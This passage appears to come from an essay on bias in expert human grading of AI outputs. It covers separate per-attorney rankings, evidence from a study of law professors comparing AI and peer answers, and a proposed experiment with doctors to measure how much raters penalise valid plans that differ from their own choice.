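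Suppose model X writes cautious contracts and model Y writes aggressive ones. Attorney A prefers X in 80% of comparisons, and Attorney B prefers X in 20%. The models would tie in a pooled ranking, while separate rankings would show that each attorney prefers a different model. Attorney B's taste would then no longer lower X's rank for someone who wants cautious contracts.

A separate ranking for each attorney needs much more data, because one attorney's comparisons can no longer fill gaps in another's. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 comparisons. At the median pace in *JudgmentBench*, each attorney would need about three hours for each pair of models. A new model would need new comparisons unless an automatic grader could predict each attorney's choices.

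LegalBench V2 will test graders that predict which response an expert attorney would prefer, according to its project page. In the page's worked example, one summary of a court opinion is better in every way, so experts should agree on it. It states the holding first and notes its limits, while the other buries the holding and omits the limits. Separate rankings are more useful when experts disagree, but like the PAL reward model, they can't show whether an unusual preference is justified.

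A simpler option is to accept a range of scores when testing an automatic grader. Nagl cites a study in which judges selected for matching a single forced label performed up to 31% worse. Accepting several scores would stop developers from rejecting a grader just because its scores match a defensible minority view among experts. However, a wide range can hide real grading errors.

### An experiment that would measure the bias

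The dataset from *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) comes close to what a direct test needs. Sixteen US contract law professors wrote answers to some of 40 typical student questions, then made 2,918 blind comparisons between answers by colleagues and by two AI systems. The AI answers won about 75% of the comparisons with professors' answers, and every professor preferred them more often than not.

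Any reference bias was too weak to make professors favor their colleagues' answers. But an AI answer may be closer than a colleague's to what a given professor would have written. The professors also agreed with one another more than their shared preference for AI would explain. Salinas and colleagues see this as evidence of a shared professional standard, though a shared habit could produce the same agreement.

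The professors' own answers are on record, so investigators could check whether each professor favored the answer closer to their own more often than other judges of the same pair did. This comparison would not show whether writing an answer first makes a difference, because all the professors wrote answers before judging.

A dedicated experiment could use 20 medical cases, each with two valid plans, X and Y, that many doctors would choose. The plans should match in length and format. Beforehand, a separate panel would certify them against guidelines and evidence. Half of that panel would normally choose X and half Y. If the first half scores X one point above Y, and the second half scores Y one point above X, the simplest explanation is that the plans are equally good and each half slightly favors its own choice.

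As in the earlier proposal for testing the effect of answering first, 120 other doctors would record their usual choices weeks ahead, and a random half would write their own plan for each case before reading the one they score. Each doctor would score one plan per case, either beside a reference randomly chosen to recommend X or Y, or with no reference. They would also score some plans with planted errors, such as a dangerous dose.

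The penalty for departing from the doctor's usual choice would be

L = ½ × [(s_XX − s_YX) + (s_YY − s_XY)],

where the first letter is the plan and the second is the usual choice of the doctors who score it. Suppose doctors who usually choose X give X an average of 7.9 and Y an average of 6.9, while those who usually choose Y give X 6.4 and Y 7.0. Then L is half of 1.0 + 0.6, or 0.8 points. Severity and any shared view of quality cancel out, as before.

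Comparing scores for the same plan under different references would give the separate effect of a written reference. For answering first, investigators should report both L and the share of planted errors noticed. These invented results show the choice a developer might face:

| | Doctors write their own plan first | Doctors only read the output |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost by a valid alternative | 1.3 | 0.8 |
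| Planted errors noticed | 80% | 70% |

A developer who screens plans for dangerous mistakes might accept the larger penalty, but one who trains a model on the scores might not, because the model could stop giving the valid alternative.

After scoring each plan, doctors should also say whether a competent colleague could reasonably follow it. A doctor who says no to a certified plan may not know that it is standard, and telling them could correct the score. If the doctor says yes but still scores it below the matching plan, the lower score is much harder to explain as a mistake about validity.

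The experiment would be large but possible. If the noise in scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and L has a standard deviation of 0.7 points across doctors, 120 doctors rating 20 valid plans each would give about an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect of answering first. If each doctor also rated eight flawed plans, at five minutes per plan, the rating would take about 280 hours in total, not counting the time doctors spent writing their own answers. For comparison, the attorneys in *JudgmentBench* spent 242 hours.

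The results would apply best to familiar alternatives, because the panel can certify only plans it recognizes as valid. If a model proposed a treatment better than any the panel knew, the panel might reject it for the same reason the raters would. Testing how raters treat such answers would require treatments that later evidence, such as a clinical trial, had shown to work but that the raters had not yet heard of.
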